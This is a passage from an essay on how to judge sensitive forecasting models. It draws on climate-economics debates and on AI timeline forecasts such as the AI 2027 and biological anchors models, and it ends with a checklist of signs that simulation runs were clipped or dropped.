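These replies deal with the infinity but don't settle which bound to use. Conte and Kelly point out that the answer in Pindyck's model still depends on the bound he chooses. They also note that an economy with no carbon emissions would cost about 7.4% of world output in DICE. If people should pay at least that much, the recommendation is to eliminate emissions, whether the exact answer is 10% or 99%.

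The same reasoning applies to a timeline forecast. The biological anchors forecast gives the same answer on whether transformative AI is more likely than not this century if the probability beyond all hypotheses is 10% or 25%. That probability matters for this question only to someone who thinks it could exceed 42%.

### What a sensitive model is worth

The *AI 2027* timelines forecast started a dispute about whether a model this sensitive to guesses is worth having. One reader argued that modellers who choose the type of curve and then choose settings that feel right "might as well draw the graph by hand". On this view, the forecast is evidence about what some well-informed people believe, and the simulation adds little. Extrapolating a measured trend would provide a different kind of evidence because it leaves less room for judgement.

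Lifland agreed that the number of free settings was a reason to distrust the forecast. But he said he had tried not to tune them to fit his existing views, and that the modelling had changed his mind and Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, to 2028, largely because of it. Lifland also doubted that anyone could forecast AGI by extrapolation alone, since somebody still has to judge how the tests relate to real work.

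The critics are right about the headline date. If the median depends mainly on one guessed setting, it is about as reliable as that guess, however many simulations are run. But a written model is much easier to correct than an intuition. A reader exposed a serious flaw by trying a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, a test nobody could have run on an unexplained forecast of 2027.

People also disagreed about how to use such a model. The physicist who criticised the code thought people were basing major life decisions on a poor model, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. A defender replied that people who ignore the forecast still rely on another one, usually unstated, in which little changes. The defender also doubted that such plans always exist, because someone who expects AGI within a few years may need a different policy career from someone who expects it in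 thirty.

A sensitive model can help with that choice if its users look at the whole range of test results instead of just the central date. Weitzman (2011) took this approach in what he called a kind of "stress test" of the standard economic model of climate change. He argued that the model's conclusions might not be robust, without claiming that the model was wrong. A forecaster can likewise report that the median is 2052 if 10% of the probability lies beyond all the hypotheses and about a decade later if 25% does, and let readers decide which weight they believe.

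### Symptoms a reviewer can look for

A reviewer who has only the published results can still spot many of these problems.

- A spike at a round year, or in the last year of the simulation, usually means that the code clips late runs.
- If the 80th, 90th and 95th percentiles fall on nearly the same date, the code may be clipping, or a curve may reach infinity at a fixed time.
- If the 90th percentile stays put when the requirement rises by several orders of magnitude, some other limit is setting it.
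- A cumulative curve that reaches exactly 100% in the final year suggests that the modeller dropped the undated runs. If it merely approaches 100%, the modeller may have fitted a type of curve that has no room for "never".
- An average date with no stated window means that someone has removed the undated runs or given them an arbitrary date.
- If the number of runs behind the percentiles is smaller than the number simulated, the missing runs are probably the late ones.
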